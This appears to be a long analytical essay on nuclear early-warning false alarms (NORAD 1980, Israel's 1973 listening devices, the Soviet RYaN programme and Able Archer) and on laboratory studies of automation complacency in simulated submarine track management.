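At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first reading, SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard.

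Six minutes after the first reading, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. A display then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, the lowest level of formal meeting. About ten minutes later he raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers and sets off precautions. As one of these precautions, Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, so that commanders could direct forces from the aircraft if their headquarters were destroyed. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers. The president's airborne command post, near Washington, taxied into position for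 take-off, but the watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

NORAD then installed software to catch the error if it recurred, and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The Pentagon called a display conference two minutes after the first reading. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

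Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, the device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. The chip replaced zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts, so the displays did not match. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its officers could not see what their equipment was sending out.

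Random 2s can produce 200 or 2,020, but not the figures of 9,000 and 6 that Brown gave without explanation. Ford Aerospace, a contractor, concluded that the chip was the cause, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The chip is therefore the likely cause, but this has not quite been proven.

### Where the accounts disagree

The official papers differ on several details. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), puts the first reading on 3 June at 05:25 and the one on 6 June at 19:49. Hart and Goldwater give 2:26 a.m. and 3:38 p.m. Time zones do not fully explain these differences, but the two accounts give similar intervals between the events of 3 June.

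The congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) lists threat assessment conferences on both 3 and 6 June. The 6 June entry is probably a mistake. Brown and the two senators mention no such conference on that day, and a White House note written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the incident below that level.

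The most important disagreement is over why the Pentagon's duty officer escalated on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts already considered the data false, and that he called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In Brown's account, officers upgraded the conference after the 220 missiles appeared and asked NORAD for an assessment, which suggests they were less sure the data were false. Budura's chronology seems to put the last false reading six minutes before the upgrade, which fits Hart and Goldwater's account better. If they are right, a command aircraft took off because of a conference that was called to confirm there was no threat.

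### One format for two purposes

Sending a filler message was sensible, but it should not have been built from a blank attack warning, because a single wrong digit could turn the 000 sent on a healthy line into a report of 200 missiles. If the filler had used a different format, the same fault would probably have produced a garbled line test, which a technician would have dealt with.

The second weakness was that nothing checked whether the message leaving the multiplexer matched the one NORAD's computers had produced. GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. A common remedy is a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With a 16-bit number, about one in 65,000 randomly altered messages would get through.

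The sender must calculate the check number before anything can corrupt the message. If the faulty multiplexer had calculated it after inserting the 2s, the check would have matched and the receivers would have accepted the false count. The check therefore has to cover the whole path from the computer that produces the count to the display that shows it.

The same design could also have hidden a real attack. If a fault had replaced real missile counts with zeros, the command posts would have kept receiving normal reports over lines that were evidently working. There is no record of this happening, and the direct satellite feed would have given some protection. But such a fault would be much harder to discover than one that produced false missile counts, because it would have no visible effect until there was an attack or a test with non-zero counts.

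### The repairs

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and lost some displays that helped it assess an attack in detail. It then changed the filler to a standard communications test message with no missile counts. It also added cyclic redundancy checks and software to trace each message through its preparation.

Other changes let people catch errors sooner. NORAD got a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever an actual warning message went out. The command posts kept a telephone connection open so officers could override a false display.

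SAC also changed its procedure. Before June, its duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, in most conditions, he first compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC waited for either direct sensor data or a statement of confidence from NORAD before raising its alert.

In a second memo to Carter, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained why SAC had reacted so quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Starting the engines on a doubtful warning took little effort and was easy to reverse. The new rule gave up a little of that speed for fewer false alerts, which was sensible as long as the direct sensors were working.

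GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring after the repairs, and that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts still did not process data identically.

### What repeated false alarms do to trust

In his memo of 7 June, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Ignoring a real alarm for this reason would be an unusual omission error, in which the machine gives the alert but people have learned to disregard it.

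NORAD spokesmen told the two senators that computer or communications faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. Three false readings in ten days is roughly 40 times that rate, so officers had reason to give the NORAD-fed displays about a fortieth of their former weight until someone fixed the fault.

In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978) gave Carter a lower count in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, which reported seven false alarms since 1960. The two counts probably use different definitions, but a president who relied on the lower one would have had too much confidence in the equipment.

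Distrust of faulty equipment becomes dangerous when it spreads to equipment that works or persists after the fault is repaired. In June 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly throughout. An officer who concluded that "the warning system" was unreliable might have discounted their data too, although those data were the best evidence that the alarms were false.

On 6 June, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft just as quickly as before, so three days of suspicion had not made it ignore the display. The Pentagon did not escalate this time, and SAC's alert lasted about half as long. Officers seem to have learned from the first alert rather than become complacent, but the evidence is weak because NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault that afternoon and people there partly expected it to recur.

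After an earlier false alert in November 1979, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An adversary able to insert such data could use false alarms to make the defenders slower to believe a real one, though the senators had no evidence that anyone had tried this.

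### Judgement, luck and a calm week

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly evaluated the computer's error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown went further and told Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. In 1985, however, a GAO official testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

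The senators are more convincing on how close the country came to war. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off, and senior leaders would have had to make several more decisions before any attack. But when journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to signs of an American alert, a US defence official would not rule it out.

The officers also had unusually good evidence to judge by. They said they dismissed the warnings because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. NORAD's data showed that the sensors were working, so a malfunction did not explain the lack of detections. Brown wrote that the appropriate people recognised the error within two to three minutes.

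Two of those three reasons were missing on 9 November 1979, when test data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes screens showing 1,400 missiles in the pattern of a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The same warning appeared at several command posts. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, although NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The remaining check was the direct sensor data, which showed no launches. The Air Force later moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

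The sensors can be wrong as well. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought in Brown, Brzezinski and the country's top military officer. He held back because no second radar had confirmed the track. He was right, but he departed from the procedure to make that judgement, with four or five minutes left.

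Sceptics reply that officers could easily doubt the June warnings because nothing else suggested a war was coming. US-Soviet relations were poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan less than six months before, but the two countries were not in a direct military confrontation that week. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that serious tension with Moscow, or Soviet missile tests at the same time, might have made officials more nervous and led them to launch bombers or worse.

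An invented example suggests how much the setting could matter. Suppose a false display appears on one night in 1,000, and the direct sensors would miss a real mass launch one time in 1,000. The display multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000 and the quiet sensors divide them by 1,000, so the odds return to what they were before the alert. Those might be one in a million in an ordinary week, but one in a hundred in a severe crisis, which nobody could safely dismiss. The erratic numbers of June 1980 would have lowered the odds further, but the data of November 1979 would not have.

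The June alerts are therefore good evidence that trained people can reject a crude error when they have an independent source of information and no strong reason to expect an attack. They are much weaker evidence that people would reject a plausible error during a crisis.

The officers could also telephone one another. The New York Times reported that the alert reached missile-submarine crews too, though the Pentagon's fact sheet did not mention this. A submerged crew could not safely call NORAD to check a false warning and had no direct feed from the satellites. It would depend on headquarters to find the error and broadcast a correction.

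## Israel in 1973 and the Soviet RYaN programme

In June 1980 American officers dismissed a false alarm because sensors they trusted had detected no missiles. Israel's leaders had been similarly reassured in October 1973 when their secret listening devices gave no warning, but the devices were off for most of the week before Egypt and Syria attacked. The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake in the early 1980s. Its RYaN programme, which looked for preparations for a Western nuclear attack, collected so many supposed signs of one that it probably added to Soviet leaders' fears, although the West was planning no attack.

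### Israel's "insurance policy"

The devices that Israeli officials called the "special means of collection" tapped telephone and cable lines on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal. By one account, they could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Exactly how they worked is still secret. The few people who knew of them called them Israel's "insurance policy", according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. In the summer of 1972 Yoel Ben Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit, relied on them when he promised the prime minister, Golda Meir, a timely warning of any war.

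The devices appeared to work in May 1973, when a large Egyptian exercise led Israel to prepare for war and the intercepts correctly indicated that it was only an exercise. Israeli leaders became confident that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack, although the May episode had not tested whether the devices could detect one.

Using the devices risked letting Egyptian technicians find them or feed them false information, and it drained batteries that only commandos could replace. That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises the work of the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, identifies the equipment as one of the special means, while Israel Hayom describes it as not directly linked to them. From then on operators ran only occasional checks,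 and only the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, could order full use of the devices.

### The week before the war

On 1 October, Egypt began an exercise that concealed its preparations for the attack. Menachem Digli, who was in charge of collecting intelligence, asked Zeira two or three times a day to activate the devices. Digli described these requests after the war to the Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports on the commission's records.

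| Date in 1973 | Events | The devices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 October | Egypt's exercise begins | Off |
| Tuesday 2 October | Digli asks again, and Zeira refuses | Off |
| Thursday 4 October | Soviet advisers and their families leave Egypt and Syria overnight | On overnight, either for a technical check or to listen |
| Friday 5 October, morning | Defence minister Moshe Dayan asks Zeira about the Egyptian lines | Off since 6 a.m. or on until 11 a.m., depending on the account |
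| Friday night | Zeira agrees to full activation | On |
| Saturday 6 October | An agent's warning reaches Zeira at 4 a.m., and war begins later that day | On |

On the Friday morning Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." Dayan later told the commission he had been certain the devices were on. His belief that Egypt could not plan a war without Israel knowing had depended largely on them.

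The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, believed the same. According to Ben Porat, Elazar asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use, and Zeira said they were. Elazar later explained that he knew what the devices could do, so if they had produced no sign of war, he assumed all was well. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the commission he was "shocked, not surprised" to learn that the devices had been off.

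For most of that week the devices were not operating, but their users took the lack of alarming intercepts as a sign that nothing unusual was happening. Dayan's question could not have revealed the mistake, because he asked what the devices had picked up. To discover it, he would have had to ask which devices were on and how long they had been on.

### Zeira's test for switching them on

Zeira told the commission that he would activate the devices only in "a situation of uncertainty". He had felt uncertain at the start of the week and again when the Soviet advisers left, but in between he had no doubt that Egypt was holding an exercise. This rule kept the devices off whenever he was confident, even if he was wrong. In the same testimony he described sources of this kind as his insurance in case his analysts were mistaken.

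Zeira had reason to be cautious, since a discovered device could give no warning later. Suppose, for illustration, that listening for a week carried a 5% risk of losing the devices, that they had a 50% chance of detecting preparations for war, and that a surprise attack would do 100 times as much harm as losing them. If *p* is the probability of war, listening is worthwhile when *p* × 0.5 × 100 exceeds 0.05, or when *p* is above 0.1%. On these numbers, Zeira would have been justified in refusing only if he was more than 99.9% sure that there would be no war.

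### Deception or misplaced trust

Bar-Joseph accuses Zeira of deliberately misleading his superiors. He told Israel Hayom that Zeira knew they thought the devices were on and let them keep thinking so, which he called "calculated". The abstract of his article *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) more mildly describes a "communication breakdown". He admits that Zeira's motive is a mystery.

Zeira defends himself partly by appeal to his duties, but he also says he has a document from the operator showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on the Friday, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that the devices were used to gather intelligence, citing a telegram sent to Digli that afternoon that listed the lines covered and the few minor items heard. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit responsible for the devices, says Zeira allowed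 only a technical check that was to end by 6 a.m., at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. Bar-Joseph adds that a malfunction kept one device running for several more hours, which might explain why both sides have evidence for their version.

If Zeira is right about the Friday, "totally quiet" may have been literally true when he said it, but it would still have misled anyone who thought the devices had been on all week. Zeira confirmed that he had turned down Digli's requests without consulting Elazar, saying that he did not pass decisions within his authority up to his superiors. He said that his answer to Dayan's question had not referred to the devices.

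The historian Adam Raz agrees that Zeira misled Elazar but thinks that Dayan knew the devices were off. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, he argues that Dayan wanted a war in which the Arab states attacked first and Israel then held a new defensive line, a plan that did not require knowing the hour of the attack. According to Raz, Elazar and Meir did not get the information because they opposed that policy. His theory supplies the motive that Bar-Joseph cannot find, but it contradicts Dayan's testimony. Even if Dayan's plan did not depend on a warning, that does not prove he knew he would not get one.

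There is good evidence that Zeira left his superiors with a false belief, although Dayan and Elazar had an interest in blaming him. The evidence that he meant to deceive them is weaker, because the claim that he gave a false answer to a direct question from Elazar rests on other officers' memories of what Elazar told them.

It is also unclear what the devices would have picked up. Kipnis says the Egyptians sent the order to switch from exercise to attack at the last minute, by hand, in paper envelopes. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for electronic intelligence on the Egyptian front, says there was enough evidence without the devices and that they would have changed nothing. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, recalls that once the devices were fully on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war. Zeira, however, testified that they gave no sign of war until it started.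 But if Elazar had known that the devices were off, he would have had less reason to discount the other evidence and might have called up the reserves sooner.

### How an exercise explains away a build-up

Plenty of other evidence pointed to an attack. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes a report from mid-September that Egypt and Syria had planned a joint operation and would disguise their troop movements as training. Another report, dated 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions. Yet American intelligence still considered major hostilities unlikely in a memorandum of 4 October.

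The American analysts doubted that Egypt would attack because its president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war repeatedly over the previous two years, and similar manoeuvres in earlier years had been harmless. They also assumed that Israel would know if an attack was coming. Israel's confidence relied partly on the devices in Egypt, so the false belief that they were switched on may have helped to reassure Washington as well.

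An announced exercise makes a build-up less alarming because it gives an innocent reason for the same movements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given week is 2%, that troops always mass before an attack, and that they mass in only 1% of peaceful weeks without an exercise. Seeing them mass should then raise the estimate to 67%. If troops also mass in every exercise, seeing them mass during one should leave the estimate at 2%.

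But an attacker can choose to hold an exercise as cover. If exercises take place in 10% of peaceful weeks and 80% of weeks before an attack, an exercise should raise the estimated probability of an attack from 2% to 14%. The Soviet Union had recently used an exercise this way, to prepare its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The most useful evidence is what an exercise would not explain. If Soviet advisers' families were 20 times as likely to leave before an attack as during an exercise, their departure should raise the estimate from 14% to about 77%. Zeira called the evacuation the most serious sign, but still did not expect Egypt and Syria to attack.

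### RYaN's computer model

RYaN is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". The programme combined a computer model that compared Soviet and American power with a worldwide search by intelligence officers for signs of an attack. The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2015) published the declassified text.

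The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received results monthly.

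The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 but preferred a score of 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also reported a claim, from a source whose name is redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The board found no link between the model and any military plan, and did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo.

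A single score made the result look more precise than it was. Suppose the model had only two elements, and the Soviet Union scored 90 on military strength and 30 on its economy. With equal weights, the weighted average would be 60, the safe level. If the economy counted three times as much, the same scores would average 45, the level of 1984. The board suspected that the model's apparent objectivity appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

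The score also measured strength, not intentions. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. If American power grew by 4% a year and Soviet power by 1%, a score of 60 would fall to 45 in about ten years without any hostile act. An American decision to attack would not have changed the score unless it also changed the balance of power.

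Soviet leaders had reason to feel vulnerable. American simulations of the nuclear balance suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime aims. None of its long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and most of its missile submarines were in port.

### Blood drives and newspaper stories

In May 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB then made watching for signs of an attack its top priority abroad. In February 1983 it sent its London station a standing order to uncover preparations for a nuclear strike, with 20 tasks that included checking blood bank stocks and watching the heads of churches and banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a collection of translated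 East German intelligence files with commentary, describes a KGB catalogue from the mid-1980s that listed 292 indicators, including some about the White House parking lot.

Stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The rule was sensible in principle because Moscow did not have to guess what a station's silence meant. Israel had no similar rule requiring anyone to report to Dayan or Elazar on the special means.

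In practice, officers learned to send reports even when they saw no threat. Those in London who worked on RYaN did not believe that an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still forwarded a story about a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper's account of a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

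These reports usually reached Moscow without a named source or any context, so headquarters could not easily tell whether the information came from a newspaper or from secret intelligence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the process a vicious circle in which Moscow demanded alarming information, became alarmed by what it received and demanded more.

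A long list of indicators also produces alarming findings by chance. East German intelligence thought it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a month with no attack in preparation, about 11 would appear each month on average. Headquarters would need to know how many usually appeared to interpret that number, but officers who report only what looks suspicious do not provide that information.

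*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between Wolf's East German foreign intelligence service and the KGB's Lev Shapkin, who warned against being deceived by the programme's large number of indicators. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might not require many of the preparations on the list. Shapkin wanted to keep only the indicators of preparations that an attack would require. This was a good test because the absence of an indispensable preparation is strong evidence that no attack is coming, while a blood drive is almost no evidence either way.

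The programme's watchers recorded trivia, but they also identified aircraft from which an American president could command a nuclear war. Nate Jones, one of the commentators on the East German files, thinks the full catalogue of indicators looks more rational than the short list Gordievsky published. The programme was hard to stop, and it continued into 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

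### Shorter launch times on Soviet submarines

The fear of a surprise attack also changed how the Soviet navy ran its missile submarines. Only 15 to 18% of them were usually on patrol or on the way there, and Moscow had learned from an American spy ring how well the US Navy could track them. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the time allowed for submarines on duty to launch after an order fell from four hours before 1980 to three hours by October 1980, and to 20 minutes sometime between 1982 and 1985. In 1981 the navy told boats under repair to be ready in 48 hours instead of eight days, which lower-level officers thought unrealistic.

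Faster launches made the force harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which should have made a crisis safer, but they also left less time to discover that a warning was false. The United States could mistake a fleet dispersing to survive an attack for one preparing to start a war. In the spring of 1984, about 23 Soviet missile submarines took part in the largest such dispersal that American intelligence had detected.

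### How close Able Archer came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used a new message format and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages of alert. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow in about eight minutes.

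The Soviet response was unusual. The air force suspended nearly all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft went on 30-minute readiness. On 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its stations in Western Europe urgent telegrams reporting an alert at American bases. Gordievsky says that there was no such alert and that the telegrams implied the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

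Many American analysts doubted that Soviet leaders were really afraid. In joint estimates in May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies stated firmly that Moscow did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed its talk of war as propaganda. Only selected air units had raised their readiness, and the United States detected no large-scale preparations. Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, asked why the Soviets had not raised such a serious fear through diplomatic channels. A 1988 estimate still noted that Soviet leaders had not taken some precautions appropriate to an expected surprise attack.

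One weakness in the doubters' case was that analysts based their picture of a limited alert partly on the assumption that Soviet units on which they had no information had not raised their readiness. At first they also saw nothing abnormal in the suspension of flights, because it coincided with a Soviet holiday, and they did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise.

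The best evidence that the fear was real is how much the Soviet Union spent responding to it. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a memorandum arguing that propaganda costs little but many of the Soviet measures were expensive. For example, the army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. Reagan called the events "really scary" and, according to the National Security Archive, wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us". The measures spanned several years, so they are better evidence of a general fear of war than of panic during one week in November.

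The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing either to strike first or to retaliate, and preparations for the two look much the same from outside. Some historians rank the episode second only to the Cuban missile crisis, while others see much less danger in it.

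The board seems right that the fear was real, but there is no public evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. RYaN reports from November 1983 might settle the matter, but none are available, and the East German files contain little about that month because East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985.

Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that Soviet air units had raised their alert and advised against raising American readiness in reply. An American alert could have made things worse, because the KGB had told its stations to look for one. Perroots did not know about the war scare, and the board called his choice "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

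### Fixed assumptions

Zeira assumed there would be no war, so he explained a build-up on two fronts as an exercise and saw no need to check. The KGB assumed that the United States might be preparing to attack, so it counted a blood drive as a warning. American analysts in 1984 assumed that Soviet leaders were not afraid, and decided that each unusual Soviet action could be explained on its own. They gave less weight to how unlikely it was that so many would happen together.

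The machines had a limited part in these errors. Israeli leaders were wrong about whether their devices were on, but the devices had no significant malfunction. In Moscow, the fear of attack had other sources, including Soviet military doctrine and memories of the German invasion of 1941, though the computer model assigned it a score. The model is closer than the Israeli devices to the decision-support tools now proposed for nuclear command, because its designers built their assumption about American intentions into how the score was to be interpreted, so new data could change the score without testing the assumption.

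The board proposed that analysts set out each plausible explanation in full, with its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance that the Soviet fear was real at only 10%. If a miss again did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, that chance would still be well above the 2% at which a warning is worthwhile. The president could have responded to the warning with a small step, such as dropping the simulated alert stages from the next exercise.

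## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

People who work with reliable software usually perform better and find the work easier, but they are more likely to miss its failures. Psychologists can test this in a laboratory by comparing people who have the software's help with people who don't, a comparison that accidents and wars don't allow. The experiments closest to a missile-submarine patrol simulate tracking nearby ships. They last hours, while a patrol lasts months, and most of the participants are students.

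### Missed failures and rare targets

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 volunteers on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, each volunteer kept the aircraft on course, managed its fuel and watched engine gauges. Software dealt with most engine faults, and the volunteer had to step in when it missed one. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

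After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose software had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose software varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, did well in both conditions. The problem therefore came from monitoring software of constant reliability while doing other work, as a watch officer on a submarine does.

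At those rates, the less reliable software may have produced the safer team. Software that is right 87.5% of the time misses 12.5 faults in 100, and a person who catches a third of those leaves about 8. Software that alternates between the two levels misses 28 on average, but a person who catches four-fifths of those leaves fewer than 6. Much more reliable software can still make the team safer, because a system that was right 99.9% of the time would miss only one fault in 1,000 even if its operator caught nothing. The danger is greatest when software is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still misses too many faults to work unchecked.

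*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) bears more closely on how people respond when a monitoring system reports that all is normal. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an aid that announced events needing a response and some with only the gauges. On a few events the aid stayed silent, although the gauges showed what was happening. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students who had never had it.

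In the crisis example used earlier, there was still a 4.8% chance of a change after the monitor reported normal. If an operator also checked the raw data and missed only 3% of the changes the monitor missed, that chance would fall to about 0.15% when neither reported a change. If the operator missed 41%, it would be about 2%, which is still lower than with the monitor alone, but much of the protection the operator was meant to provide would be lost.

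People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they work without a machine's help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when tools were rare, volunteers could see them just as well but were more inclined to answer "nothing there".

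### Simulated submarine tracking

Track management is the job of keeping a submarine's plot of nearby ships accurate. In the laboratory version, a participant watches ships move around the submarine, classifies them from their behaviour, marks each ship's closest approach, and dives when necessary. Much of this research comes from the University of Western Australia. The university's grant record *Human-Machine performance and design for submarine Track Management* lists A$106,061 from Australia's defence research agency for a 2015 project.

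The researchers measure both performance and situation awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. One way to measure situation awareness is to ask questions during the task, such as which ship will come closest, and record how quickly and accurately the participant answers.

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft, 2017) reports three experiments with software that collected and analysed information but made no decisions. In one version the software was always on, in another the participants switched it on and off, and in a third it came on when the task became busy.

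In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues tested two versions of more automated software, one that recommended actions and one that acted by itself. Late in the session, the software misclassified ships without warning. The table compares each version with doing the work by hand, except where noted.

| What the software did | Performance on the automated tasks | Workload | Situation awareness | Noticing a failure | Return to manual work |
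|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised information, always on (Chen) | Better | Lower | Worse | Not reported | No significant loss |
| Organised information, switched by the participant (Chen) | Moderately better | Lower | Worse | Not reported | No significant loss |
| Organised information, on when busy (Chen) | No benefit | No benefit | Worse | Not reported | No significant loss |
| Recommended actions (Tatasciore) | Better | Lower | No loss reported | Better than when the software acted | No loss reported |
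| Acted by itself (Tatasciore) | Perfect until the failure | Lower | No loss | Worse than with recommendations | No loss, but less accurate just after the failure |

All three versions in Chen's experiments also made participants worse at a task that needed similar information but had no software support. A likely reason is that people who work out a ship's course themselves remember it and can use it for other tasks. The software that recommended actions had a similar effect, but the software that acted by itself did not, perhaps because it left people more time for the remaining work.

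The last row of the table is the most worrying for a navy. Participants whose software acted by itself reported less strain, knew as much about the ships around them as people who had done everything by hand, and made no errors on the automated tasks while the software worked. The weakness appeared only when the software made a mistake and people had to notice, so a navy that tested such a system only in normal running would miss it.

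Noticing that automation has failed seems to be harder than taking over from it. In an earlier experiment, *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore's group either removed the software late in the task or made its recommendations wrong. Students could resume the work by hand when they knew the software had been removed, and they also coped when its recommendations were wrong. When a design leaves the action to a person, that person has a regular occasion to check what the software recommends.

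These results only partly match the wider literature. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These harms were most likely once software moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the submarine simulations, however, even software that only organised information reduced situation awareness. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* repeats the slogan based on this meta-analysis, "the higher they are, the further they fall", but misleadingly summarises the study as finding that more automation harmed performance overall.

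### A simulated control room

Information can get lost between members of a submarine's team. Australia's defence research agency and the University of Western Australia built a simulated control room with separate stations for sonar, the periscope, calculating each ship's movements, and managing the tracks. In *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) compared two sets of displays. One showed operators only the information from their own station, so they had to ask for the rest. The other showed them all the information they needed, including information from other stations.

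The researchers scored each team by how far its plot placed ships from their true positions, with penalties for delay. They gave more weight to errors about dangerous ships. Errors about warships counted three times as much as errors about merchant ships, and errors about fishing boats counted twice as much. Errors about ships within 5,000 yards counted three times as much as errors about ships beyond 10,000 yards. An error about a nearby warship therefore counted nine times as much as the same error about a distant merchant ship, before further weights for the ship's course and behaviour.

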